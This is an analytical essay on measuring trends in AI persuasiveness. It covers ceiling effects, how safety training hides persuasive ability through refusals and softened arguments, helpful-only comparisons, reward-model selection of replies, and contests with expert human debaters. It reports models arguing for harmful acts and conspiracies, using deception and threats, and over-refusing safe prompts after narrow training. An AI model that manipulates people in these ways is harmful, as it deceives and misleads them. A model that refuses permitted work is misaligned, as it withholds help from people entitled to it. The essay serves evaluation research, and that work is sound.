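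The same note describes a problem that METR has not been able to correct. When METR has no timing for a task, it uses an estimate, and about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. Overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest in the suite, so the longest tasks probably take less time than their labels indicate. That inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough method suggests reducing those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, so if models from two years earlier needed no correction, measured growth would fall by about a quarter of a doubling a year, which is a little under a tenth of the rate METR was then reporting.

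The errors that researchers have estimated in METR's trend are modest compared with the growth itself. Changing the tasks had the largest effect, shortening the doubling time by about a fifth. Similar errors would distort a persuasion trend more. If the persuasive effect grows by only a point or two a year, a one-point change in the gap between measured and latent ability can hide most of a year's progress.

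### Ceilings on attitude scales

A trend can also bend while the elicitation gap stays the same, because the scale runs out. Take an invented experiment in which half the participants start at 40 on a 100-point scale and half start at 90. Each new model argues well enough to move people eight points further than the last, if they have that much room:

| Model | Shift with unlimited room | Shift from 40 | Shift from 90 | Measured effect |
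|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 16 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Third | 24 | 24 | 10 | 17 |

The models improve by eight points each time, but the measured gains are five and then four. Persuasion appears to be improving more slowly, even though the researchers have not changed how they elicit it.

The ceiling also distorts measurements of the gap. Suppose that, with unlimited room, plain prompts would produce a shift of 8 points from the first model and strong elicitation would produce 16. For the second model, the figures are 16 and 24, so the true gap is 8 points for both models. On the bounded scale, shifts of 8, 16 and 24 are measured as 8, 13 and 17. The measured gap is therefore 5 points for the first model and 4 for the second, so the gap appears to be closing.

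Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting people who start out disagreeing with the statement, or by reporting results separately for each starting attitude. They need to use the same approach in every study, because a change in who takes part can also distort the trend. Resistance to persuasion may also limit the average to well below the top of the scale, since some participants will not change their minds on a subject however good the argument is.

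### Ceilings on sets of tasks

Scores on an ordinary benchmark cannot exceed 100%, so, as Lewis points out, a slowdown near the top does not show that AI progress is slowing. Statisticians often deal with this by stretching the scale near its ends. On the usual logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. This removes the visible flattening, but the gains are equal only because the analyst chose that curve. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the same scores as well.

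Time horizons have no fixed maximum, so if a model solved every task in the suite, its fitted horizon would have no upper limit. When a model is close to that point, the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

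Models now fail so few of the tasks that details of the analysis can affect the estimate. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to a little over seven. Most of the drop came from removing a few machine learning research problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks.

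Better performance can even lower a model's measured time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strict improvement, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) said that improvement on tasks a model solves about 20% of the time can likewise lower its 80% horizon, because one simple curve is fitted to both easy and hard tasks.

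A bounded attitude scale makes growth in persuasion look slower than it is. When models can complete nearly all the tasks in a set, their estimated time horizons can be too long or too short. Averaging over more models does not necessarily help, because the newest models are all near the limit of what the same task set can measure.

The obvious remedy is a harder test, like the one METR introduced in November, but a new test can change both the scale and the elicitation gap. Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change as the models do. If several measures show an acceleration at once, this shared design practice may be the cause, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

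Researchers can check for a break by running the same models on the old test and the new one. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models in its original series when it enlarged the suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to their scaffolds. Once a developer withdraws a model, outside researchers also can't measure how far its original score fell short of its ability, so they may never know the size of the elicitation gap at the start of a trend.

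## How far safety training lowers measured persuasion

Safety training can lower a persuasion score by making a model refuse to argue for a position or argue less forcefully than it could. In the second case, the model may hedge, present the other side or leave out the best evidence. Unlike a refusal, this can look like a lack of ability.

A simple formula combines the two effects:

measured = (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − softening) × latent

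Softening here means the share of its latent persuasive effect that a model loses when it does argue. For example, a hypothetical model might have a latent effect of 12 points, refuse 10% of requests, and soften its arguments by 20% in the rest. Its measured effect would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 points, so safety training would hide 3.36 points, or 28% of the latent effect.

The score would be the same whether the model refused 28% of requests and argued at full strength in the rest, or never refused but made every argument 28% less persuasive. Researchers who read the transcripts would notice the refusals, but if the model weakened its arguments instead, they would probably take 8.64 points as the best it could do.

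The formula treats a refusal as having no effect on the listener. That is usually reasonable, but some recent models argue for the opposite view when asked to persuade, which can make the measured effect negative.

### Safe answers instead of refusals

Developers used to train models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full and to give only general guidance when the details could be dangerous. If it can't safely meet even part of a request, it refuses and suggests alternatives.

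During reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. In a hypothetical example, a full answer to a risky request might get 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2, and a careful partial answer 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7. Training would then favor the partial answer.

If the same training shapes how a model handles persuasion, suppression becomes harder to see. A campaign might ask for a frightening message about an opponent and get a mild one about the issues. Researchers would then record a small persuasive effect and no refusal. This is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts about topics such as crime, hate speech and private data, and did not measure persuasion.

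A falling refusal rate is hard to interpret, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. The two are one model with different safeguards. In a test with 1,350 pairs of political prompts from opposing sides, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of them, compared with 5.1% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. It also treated the two sides more evenly, partly because it handled requests to convince the user more consistently. In Anthropic's own app, where standing instructions call for even-handedness, Fable 5.1 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to acknowledge opposing views.

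A model could score well on even-handedness by arguing forcefully for whichever side the user requests. Acknowledging opposing views is closer to softening the argument, but it can also make the speaker more credible. Neither the even-handedness score nor the opposing-views score can therefore be converted into points of persuasive effect.

### Which requests models refuse

FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether models are willing to persuade, gives the most detailed picture of what they will argue for. For this test, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, assembled 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as torture.

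The model under test tries to persuade a second language model of a statement. The second model plays a person whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100. An automated judge decides whether each message attempts to persuade, and another model checks for refusals.

Every model tried to persuade on all the harmless topics, but the models differed widely on the harmful acts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tried on most of them, and GPT-4o tried on 59 of 100. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on around 30%, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost all requests involving violence, torture and human trafficking.

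Many models would argue for harmful acts that they refused to help with directly. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 harmful acts, it refused every time. Its safety training apparently taught it to recognize requests for help with a crime much better than requests to persuade someone else to commit one. A developer that tests only direct requests could overestimate how much its safeguards reduce persuasion.

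Some replies neither refused nor tried to persuade. On statements promoting mass murder, GPT-4o tried to persuade in 48% of cases, refused in 38% and did neither in 14%. Counting only refusals would miss that 14%. Qwen3-32b, a Chinese open-weight model, often did neither. For instance, when told to promote a harmful act, it discussed how to study the act instead. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the model may have been hesitant or unable to make the argument, but we can't tell which from the transcripts.

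The judge is reasonably reliable at separating attempts from other replies. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages, in a sample that deliberately included many hard cases. With four other models as judges, GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful acts stayed between 56% and 65%. But the judge could not reliably measure how hard a model was trying. When the researchers told models to argue at different intensities, the judge identified the intensity correctly 86% of the time on the coarsest scale but only 2% of the time on a 100-step scale. The test therefore measures the refusal term in the formula fairly well but gives little information about softening.

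A model that often refuses persuasion tasks may still use unethical tactics in the ones it accepts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, again with simulated listeners. Human annotators recorded the refusals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each remaining conversation for 15 unethical tactics, including deception and threats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the tested models, and it refused the most tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted.

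That comparison has a weakness, because each model was rated only on the tasks it agreed to do, so a cautious model and a permissive one were rated on different tasks. The tasks the cautious model accepted may have been unusual. Even so, the result is a reason to estimate refusal and softening separately. A researcher who assumed that a model that often refuses must also argue weakly when it complies could overestimate its latent ability.

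### Changes in 2026 models

The models in both studies are now old. FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that after it shared its results with the developers, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer harmful attempts. In February 2026 it ran the test on newer models, and Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that the developers had diverged:

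| Developer | Earlier model: attempts on harmful acts | Newer model: attempts on harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: nearly 100% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, topics that earlier models had almost never refused. Attempt rates for Google's Gemini Pro models rose and fell between releases with no overall trend.

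The same model's results can vary widely with its reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade people to commit harmful acts about 90% of the time on the low setting and about 25% on the high one. The tester's choice of setting made more difference than moving from one generation of Claude models to the next. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting.

Google also found in its own tests that Gemini 3 Pro was more willing to manipulate than earlier models. Its odds of changing a person's belief were on average about twice those of Gemini 2.5, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the model is both more willing and more persuasive. If so, part of the rise in its measured effect would come from willingness, and the rise would overstate how much its ability grew.

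### Removing the safeguards

The most direct way to estimate suppression is to compare how well a public model and a version of it without safeguards persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a conversation in which the model argued either for or against the theory. Everyone who had heard arguments for the theory then received a correction, which brought average belief below its starting point.

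There was no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. The results are therefore changes from before to after the conversation:

| Version of GPT-4o | Attempts when told to promote | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 97% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
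| Standard | 97% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | 85% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The standard model tried to promote the theories as often as the version without safeguards, so refusals explain none of the difference. By the formula, the drop from 13.6 to 11.9 points implies softening of about 13%. But the 1.7-point difference has a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.9, so the true softening could be anywhere from zero to a little under 30%.

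Debunking is a useful check because safety training doesn't discourage it. The version without safeguards was about 0.7 points worse at debunking and wrote about 820 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for the standard model. If removing the safeguards made the model a slightly weaker persuader in general, the comparison understates how much the standard model softened its case for conspiracies. Correcting for this raises the estimated difference to about 2.5 points, but the interval then runs from roughly −1 to 6. The experiment rules out very large suppression in GPT-4o on this task, but it doesn't establish much more.

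The instruction to use only true claims lowered persuasion much more. It is a prompt rather than safety training, but it shows what a model trained to be truthful might do. The model made no real attempt to argue for the conspiracy in 15% of conversations, and where it did argue for it, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. The formula predicts an effect of 0.85 × 0.64 × 11.9, or about 6.5 points, but the measured effect was 4.6. Most of the difference comes from the conversations without an attempt. In many of them the model ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points.

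The loss of persuasive effect in the compliant conversations also shows that softening is hard to see. In these conversations, the model argued earnestly and stayed within the facts. A reader would have no obvious sign that the same model could move people half again as far if it were allowed to invent evidence.

In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models with their normal safeguards. The prompt allowed the models to invent evidence:

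| Model | Complied when told to promote | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in about 16% of conversations, and in 62.5% it argued against the theory it had been told to promote. A researcher who counted only explicit refusals might have concluded that the model was very bad at persuasion.

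In FAR.AI's test, Claude Opus 4.5 refused to promote some conspiracy theories, but its successor complied almost every time in this experiment. Different prompts may explain the change. GPT-5.2's behavior may also depend on the prompt, since an instruction that openly permits lying could make a model resist more than a plain request to argue one side.

### Training a model to refuse political persuasion

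Safety training aimed at a few topics could also lower scores on others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse political propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering ordinary questions about politics. The model refused 9% of the harmful political requests before this training and 85% afterwards.

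But the model now refused 74% of safe prompts that merely looked dangerous, up from 2%. The researchers then added pairs of similar requests to the training data, one the model should refuse and one it should answer. On new pairs, this cut mistaken refusals from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell only from 92% to 88%.

The training data therefore strongly affects how far suppression spreads to permitted topics. Careless training against manipulation could produce a model that also declines to argue about fuel taxes. Commercial developers test for this mistake, and the low refusal rates in Anthropic's political test suggest they largely avoid it. The experiment counted refusals, so it did not measure whether the model also argued less forcefully when it complied.

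Willingness to persuade can also spread between topics. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuned another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 1,000 honest arguments for harmless claims. They then talked to it about the statements in FAR.AI's test without telling it to persuade anyone. Attempts to promote conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%, and attempts to promote clearly harmful acts rose from zero to 4%. The fine-tuned model tended to pick a side, whereas the original had usually given balanced replies.

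Some of the rise in a model's persuasion score after this kind of training might come from undoing its habit of balance rather than from greater skill. A developer who saw only the higher score could easily read it as a gain in skill. This possibility matters for interpreting any experiment that trains a model to persuade. Chang and colleagues did not measure whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. A direct instruction to argue one side might also have overcome the balanced style without any training.

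### Ordinary policy questions

Most of this evidence concerns subjects that rarely appear in persuasion trends. The best-known experiments use ordinary policy issues, and researchers often choose topics to avoid causing harm. For example, Anthropic researchers published a dataset of 56 claims in 2024 to study persuasiveness, and they deliberately left out malicious content and polarized subjects. If models comply fully on the topics that are tested, their refusals to promote terrorism or conspiracies don't affect the trend.

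Refusal rates support this objection. Every model in the original FAR.AI test argued for every harmless opinion, and only o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused on any controversial issues. In Anthropic's figures for political prompts, the refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. If refusals were the only form of suppression, that fall would raise the measured effect by about 3% (0.979 / 0.949), or 0.3 points on a 10-point effect, which is well below what a typical experiment could detect.

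It is less certain whether safety training weakens persuasion on ordinary topics. GPT-4o's debunking results suggest it had little effect there, since removing the safeguards did not make the model better at debunking, which it had no reason to avoid. But newer models have had more training in political balance. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that the company rewards Claude for responses that show chosen traits and values, and that it wants Claude to help people reach their own conclusions rather than steer them. It is unclear whether this weakens a one-sided argument that a user explicitly asks for.

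A good test would have the public and helpful-only versions of several model generations try to persuade people on the same ordinary policy issues, then measure how much attitudes change. The helpful-only versions would need to keep their general ability, or researchers would need to correct for the loss using a neutral task such as debunking. None of the studies here did this, so it is unknown how much safety training lowers measured persuasion in the main trends. The effect could be zero, and the GPT-4o results make a very large one unlikely for models of that generation.

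### Whether suppression is growing

Like any elicitation gap, suppression distorts the growth rate only if it changes between generations. Write r for the refusal rate and s for softening. The formula then gives the yearly percentage growth in the measured effect:

M′ / M = L′ / L − r′ / (1 − r) − s′ / (1 − s)

The last two terms are zero if r and s stay constant. Suppose instead that the invented model's successor has a latent effect of 15 points, refuses 20% of requests and softens by 30%. It scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 15 = 8.4 points, slightly below the earlier model's 8.64, although its ability has grown by a quarter.

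Anthropic has seen something similar in its tests of whether a model can plan and run an influence campaign by itself. It reported in April 2026 that its latest models refused nearly every task with their normal training and safeguards. Without either, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 became the first of its models to complete more than half the tasks. A trend based on the public models would be flat and close to zero, even though the underlying ability was rising.

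Later results from such tests are harder to compare. In July, Anthropic used an updated evaluation and judged that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was far from able to run an operation on its own. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within a range that Anthropic links to a higher level of concern about manipulation. The company called that result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated targets. Running a campaign also requires planning and tool use, so these scores partly measure agentic capability.

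Suppression of persuasion toward clearly harmful acts has grown at OpenAI since GPT-4o and at Anthropic since Claude 4 Opus, but it fell sharply at Google between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On ordinary political prompts, Anthropic's refusals have recently fallen, and there is no comparable series for softening. The evidence therefore doesn't show a general increase in suppression that would make the main measured persuasion trends flatter than the true ones.

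The effect of safety training on a trend also depends on how analysts combine the models. In the conspiracy experiments, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points. The four newer models averaged 11.6 points, which would suggest no progress, but only because GPT-5.2 lowered the average. The most persuasive of them, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2 points, nearly twice GPT-4o's effect. The comparison is rough because the later participants were about ten years younger on average and had longer conversations. If analysts instead followed the most persuasive model at each date, one developer's refusals would not hide the progress of the others, though the trend would still be distorted if the top model softened its arguments.

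## How training and prompting for persuasion raise its effect

A model that is willing to persuade can still score below its ability if it argues poorly. It may choose a weak style of argument, or send its first reply when a later attempt would have been better. Researchers can estimate this part of the gap by having the same models persuade people under different prompts, training methods and formats.

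Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that extra training for persuasion raised models' persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), describes three experiments in which 19 models tried to persuade UK adults on 707 political issues. In total, 42,357 people took part 76,977 times. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, any extra training for persuasion, and whether the model had information about the person.

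### The choice of prompt

The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Seven others gave it a strategy, such as telling stories or showing that similar people agree. The most effective prompt told it to present many facts and pieces of evidence, and had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best strategy added only 1.4 points.

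Two strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing ties the issue to the listener's own values, while deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before arguing. Human canvassers have changed attitudes with deep canvassing in field experiments, so a tester could reasonably have chosen it and made the elicitation gap larger.

The information prompt also raised persuasion significantly more for GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than ten with the others. A test that used only the other prompts would therefore have underestimated the newer models more than the older one, making the trend look too flat.

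### Picking the best of several replies

The researchers tried two ways of training for persuasion. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, so they would copy what had worked. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a model that scores another model's output. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

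A standard statistical approximation shows what determines the gain. If the true effects of the possible replies follow a normal distribution, then

gain per turn ≈ ρ × σ × c(k)

where σ is the standard deviation of those effects, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true effects, and c(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 replies, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Suppose that σ is 0.5 points and ρ is 0.4. With 12 replies the gain is 0.33 points per turn, or 2.3 over seven turns if the gains add up. Writing 100 replies instead takes about eight times the computing but raises the gain by only about half.

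In the experiments, the reward model added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open-weight models. According to the July 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the reward model raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained for general use, the reward model added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies (a smaller σ in the formula), which leaves the reward model less to choose between.

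Their results are probably a lower limit on the method's effect, because the reward model selected only among replies to the same prompt. It therefore could not switch from a story to a statistic when the listener seemed to want a statistic.

The method also partly gets around a limit on using extra computing for persuasion, which is that a campaign can't hold many conversations with the same voter and keep the best one. It can instead generate many replies and send the one the reward model predicts will work best. This prediction is far less reliable than testing a computer program by running it, and training the reward model took tens of thousands of real conversations.

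### Larger models and personal data

Across all the models, training with ten times more compute raised the persuasive effect by about 1.6 points. Among models whose developers had trained them in different ways, the gain was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

The two versions of GPT-4o suggest why. They are probably the same size, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. The later version was trained differently after its initial training on text, although OpenAI has not published what changed.

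How much of those 3.5 points counts as growth in latent ability depends on the level of elicitation assumed. If latent ability means what a model could do after further training, the August version may already have had much of the ability, and the measured growth would overstate the latent growth. If it means what a model could do with better prompts alone, the growth may be real.

Information about the listener made little difference. The researchers put it in the prompt, used it in fine-tuning and gave it to the reward model. On average it added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. Experiments that leave out personal data therefore probably miss little of current models' ability to persuade.

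To estimate the combined effect of these methods, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data would be most persuasive. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the average effect was 15.9 points (26.1 among people who initially disagreed), compared with 9.4 across all conditions. The optimization included choosing a better model, so the 6.5-point difference is not purely an elicitation gap. But it shows that an average over many conditions can be well below the best available result.

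### Facts and false claims

Most of the successful changes led the AI to make more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

The claims also became less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings, judged 81% of the 466,769 claims overall to be more accurate than not. But for the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, nearly double the average. The AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for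 ever more facts may run out of reliable ones.

False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the large model Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. In the conspiracy experiment described earlier, by contrast, limiting GPT-4o to true claims cut its effect by more than half. The results probably differ because an AI can find plenty of true facts to support either side of a tax policy, but not to support a false conspiracy theory. Training models to be accurate may therefore reduce their persuasiveness only slightly on ordinary policy questions, but much more on subjects where the facts favor one side.

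### Competing with expert persuaders

The experiments published in 2025 had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) added them in four studies with 18,978 conversations. The paper is the latest version of the study mentioned earlier, now retitled, and includes a follow-up survey from September 2026.

The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters could choose their issues, research them in advance and practice with real participants, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. The AI models used the information prompt, which had changed attitudes the most in the earlier experiments. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI.

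The AI systems were 4.6 points more persuasive than the elite debaters, or 6.0 points more in an analysis that uses only AI conversations from the same study. They were 5.9 points more persuasive than the canvassers. In the two studies with debaters, the AI systems' effect averaged 13.9 points compared with a control conversation.

That average covers Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, so the researchers used it for their fundraising study and prompted it to explain concretely what each donation would achieve. The model raised donations by 21 pence per person out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

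### An AI held to human speed

The researchers then coached debaters by letting them practice against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The debaters still ended up 4.1 points behind.

In the same study, some participants talked with an AI held to about the speed and message length of a human debater. This required more than an instruction, because models followed length limits only loosely. The researchers instead gave each model a new target every day:

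new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the conversations already collected, and M is the model's average message length so far. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 60 halfway through the conversations. The model's new target would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. If it met that target, its final average would be 51 words.

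| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 |

The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 30%, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered most. Their ratings of the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood.

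The persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points when the AI made 25 fewer claims, or 0.17 points per claim. That is less than the 0.3 points per claim in the earlier experiments, in which a typical conversation had fewer than six claims. Additional claims seem to matter less once there are already many. The comparison is rough, because the researchers changed length and speed together and the AI may have lost other advantages. They also can't tell whether each claim persuades a little, whether more claims raise the chance of finding the right one, or whether people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

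### What short messages miss

Many earlier tests had people read one short message, which limits an AI even more than the restrictions above. In a typical six-turn conversation, the restricted AI would write about 330 words and the unrestricted one more than 1,700. The single messages that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested were 200 words long.

Those messages shifted attitudes by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models added 2.9 and 3.6 points, respectively. A single-message test therefore measured only about two-thirds of the effect these models had in conversation.

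If newer models persuade better mainly because they can supply more relevant facts, a 200-word limit also hides much of their improvement over older models. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are consistent with this, but they come from separate experiments and the difference is small. Even so, an early trend of persuasion leveling off in short messages is weak evidence that it would level off in conversation.

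### What the experiments leave out

Even the 2026 experiments used text conversations between strangers. A voice might build more trust, although Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. An AI companion that someone has talked with for a year might have a much larger advantage. The study could not test this, and the researchers note that doctors and friends may also be more persuasive than the strangers who competed with the AI.

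The experiments also did not test an AI that remembers earlier conversations and returns to the subject. In the follow-up survey, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Because people had only one conversation on each issue, we can't tell whether a few reminders would have preserved more of the change or made people tired of the argument.

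Neither set of experiments compared models with and without web search, or with different amounts of reasoning before each reply. In the 2026 study, the unrestricted AI replied in under a second, which suggests it did little or no extended reasoning. An AI that looked up recent local evidence, or planned several turns ahead, might be more persuasive.

OpenAI's older tests give some indirect evidence about reasoning. In the September 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a report on its first reasoning models, people preferred short political messages from the public version of o1-preview to GPT-4o's 54% of the time, and those from the smaller o1-mini less than half the time. In the updated December 2024 version, o1 without its safeguards won only 47% of comparisons with a newer GPT-4o.

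Reasoning made a bigger difference in a game where one model had to trick another into saying a secret word. GPT-4o won 26% of the time and o1-preview about 49%. The game rewards planning over several turns more than writing a short social media post does. But the models differed in more than how long they reasoned, and the target was GPT-4o, not a person. These results are a reason to test reasoning in long conversations with people, but they can't show how large the effect would be.

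### The Forethought comparison

Linch, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, argues that experiments probably bring out less persuasive ability than models have. One reason is that researchers face practical and ethical limits that a manipulator would ignore. Linch's main numerical evidence is the comparison mentioned earlier, between the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test and the 98th in the covert Reddit experiment. Both studies use arguments from the forum r/ChangeMyView, where users award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

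The original documents support both numbers, but not the assumption that the numbers measure the same thing for the same model. In OpenAI's test, human evaluators read a post and a reply, then rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's 78.1 was the chance that evaluators would rate a random reply from the model above a random human one. OpenAI chose the human replies from among those already found persuasive. In the December version of the report, a newer GPT-4o and the o1 models all scored about 80 to 90, so part of the difference had disappeared within three months.

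The University of Zurich researchers behind *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) instead counted deltas from the people who had posted the opinions. They worked out the share of its comments that earned a delta for each AI condition, then compared it with the same share for individual users who had written at least 30 comments:

| Replies | Comments earning a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
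|---|---|---|---|
| AI with personal information | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| AI without personal information | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | | |

The two most successful conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, although Linch attributes the high score to GPT-4o. Only the fine-tuned version used GPT-4o alone, and it reached the 89th percentile among all users and the 75th among experts. This is the second case in which training on successful examples did little to increase persuasion, after the fine-tuned open-weight models in the 2025 experiments.

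The two percentiles could differ even if the AI's ability were identical. Suppose the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with the same spread for the AI and for people. A 78% chance of beating a random human reply then means that the AI's average is 1.1 standard deviations above the human average. But people's averages vary less than single replies do. If they vary half as much, which is an invented figure, the same gap is 2.2 standard deviations of people's averages, and the AI falls between the 98th and 99th percentiles of people. That would explain the whole difference without any change in elicitation.

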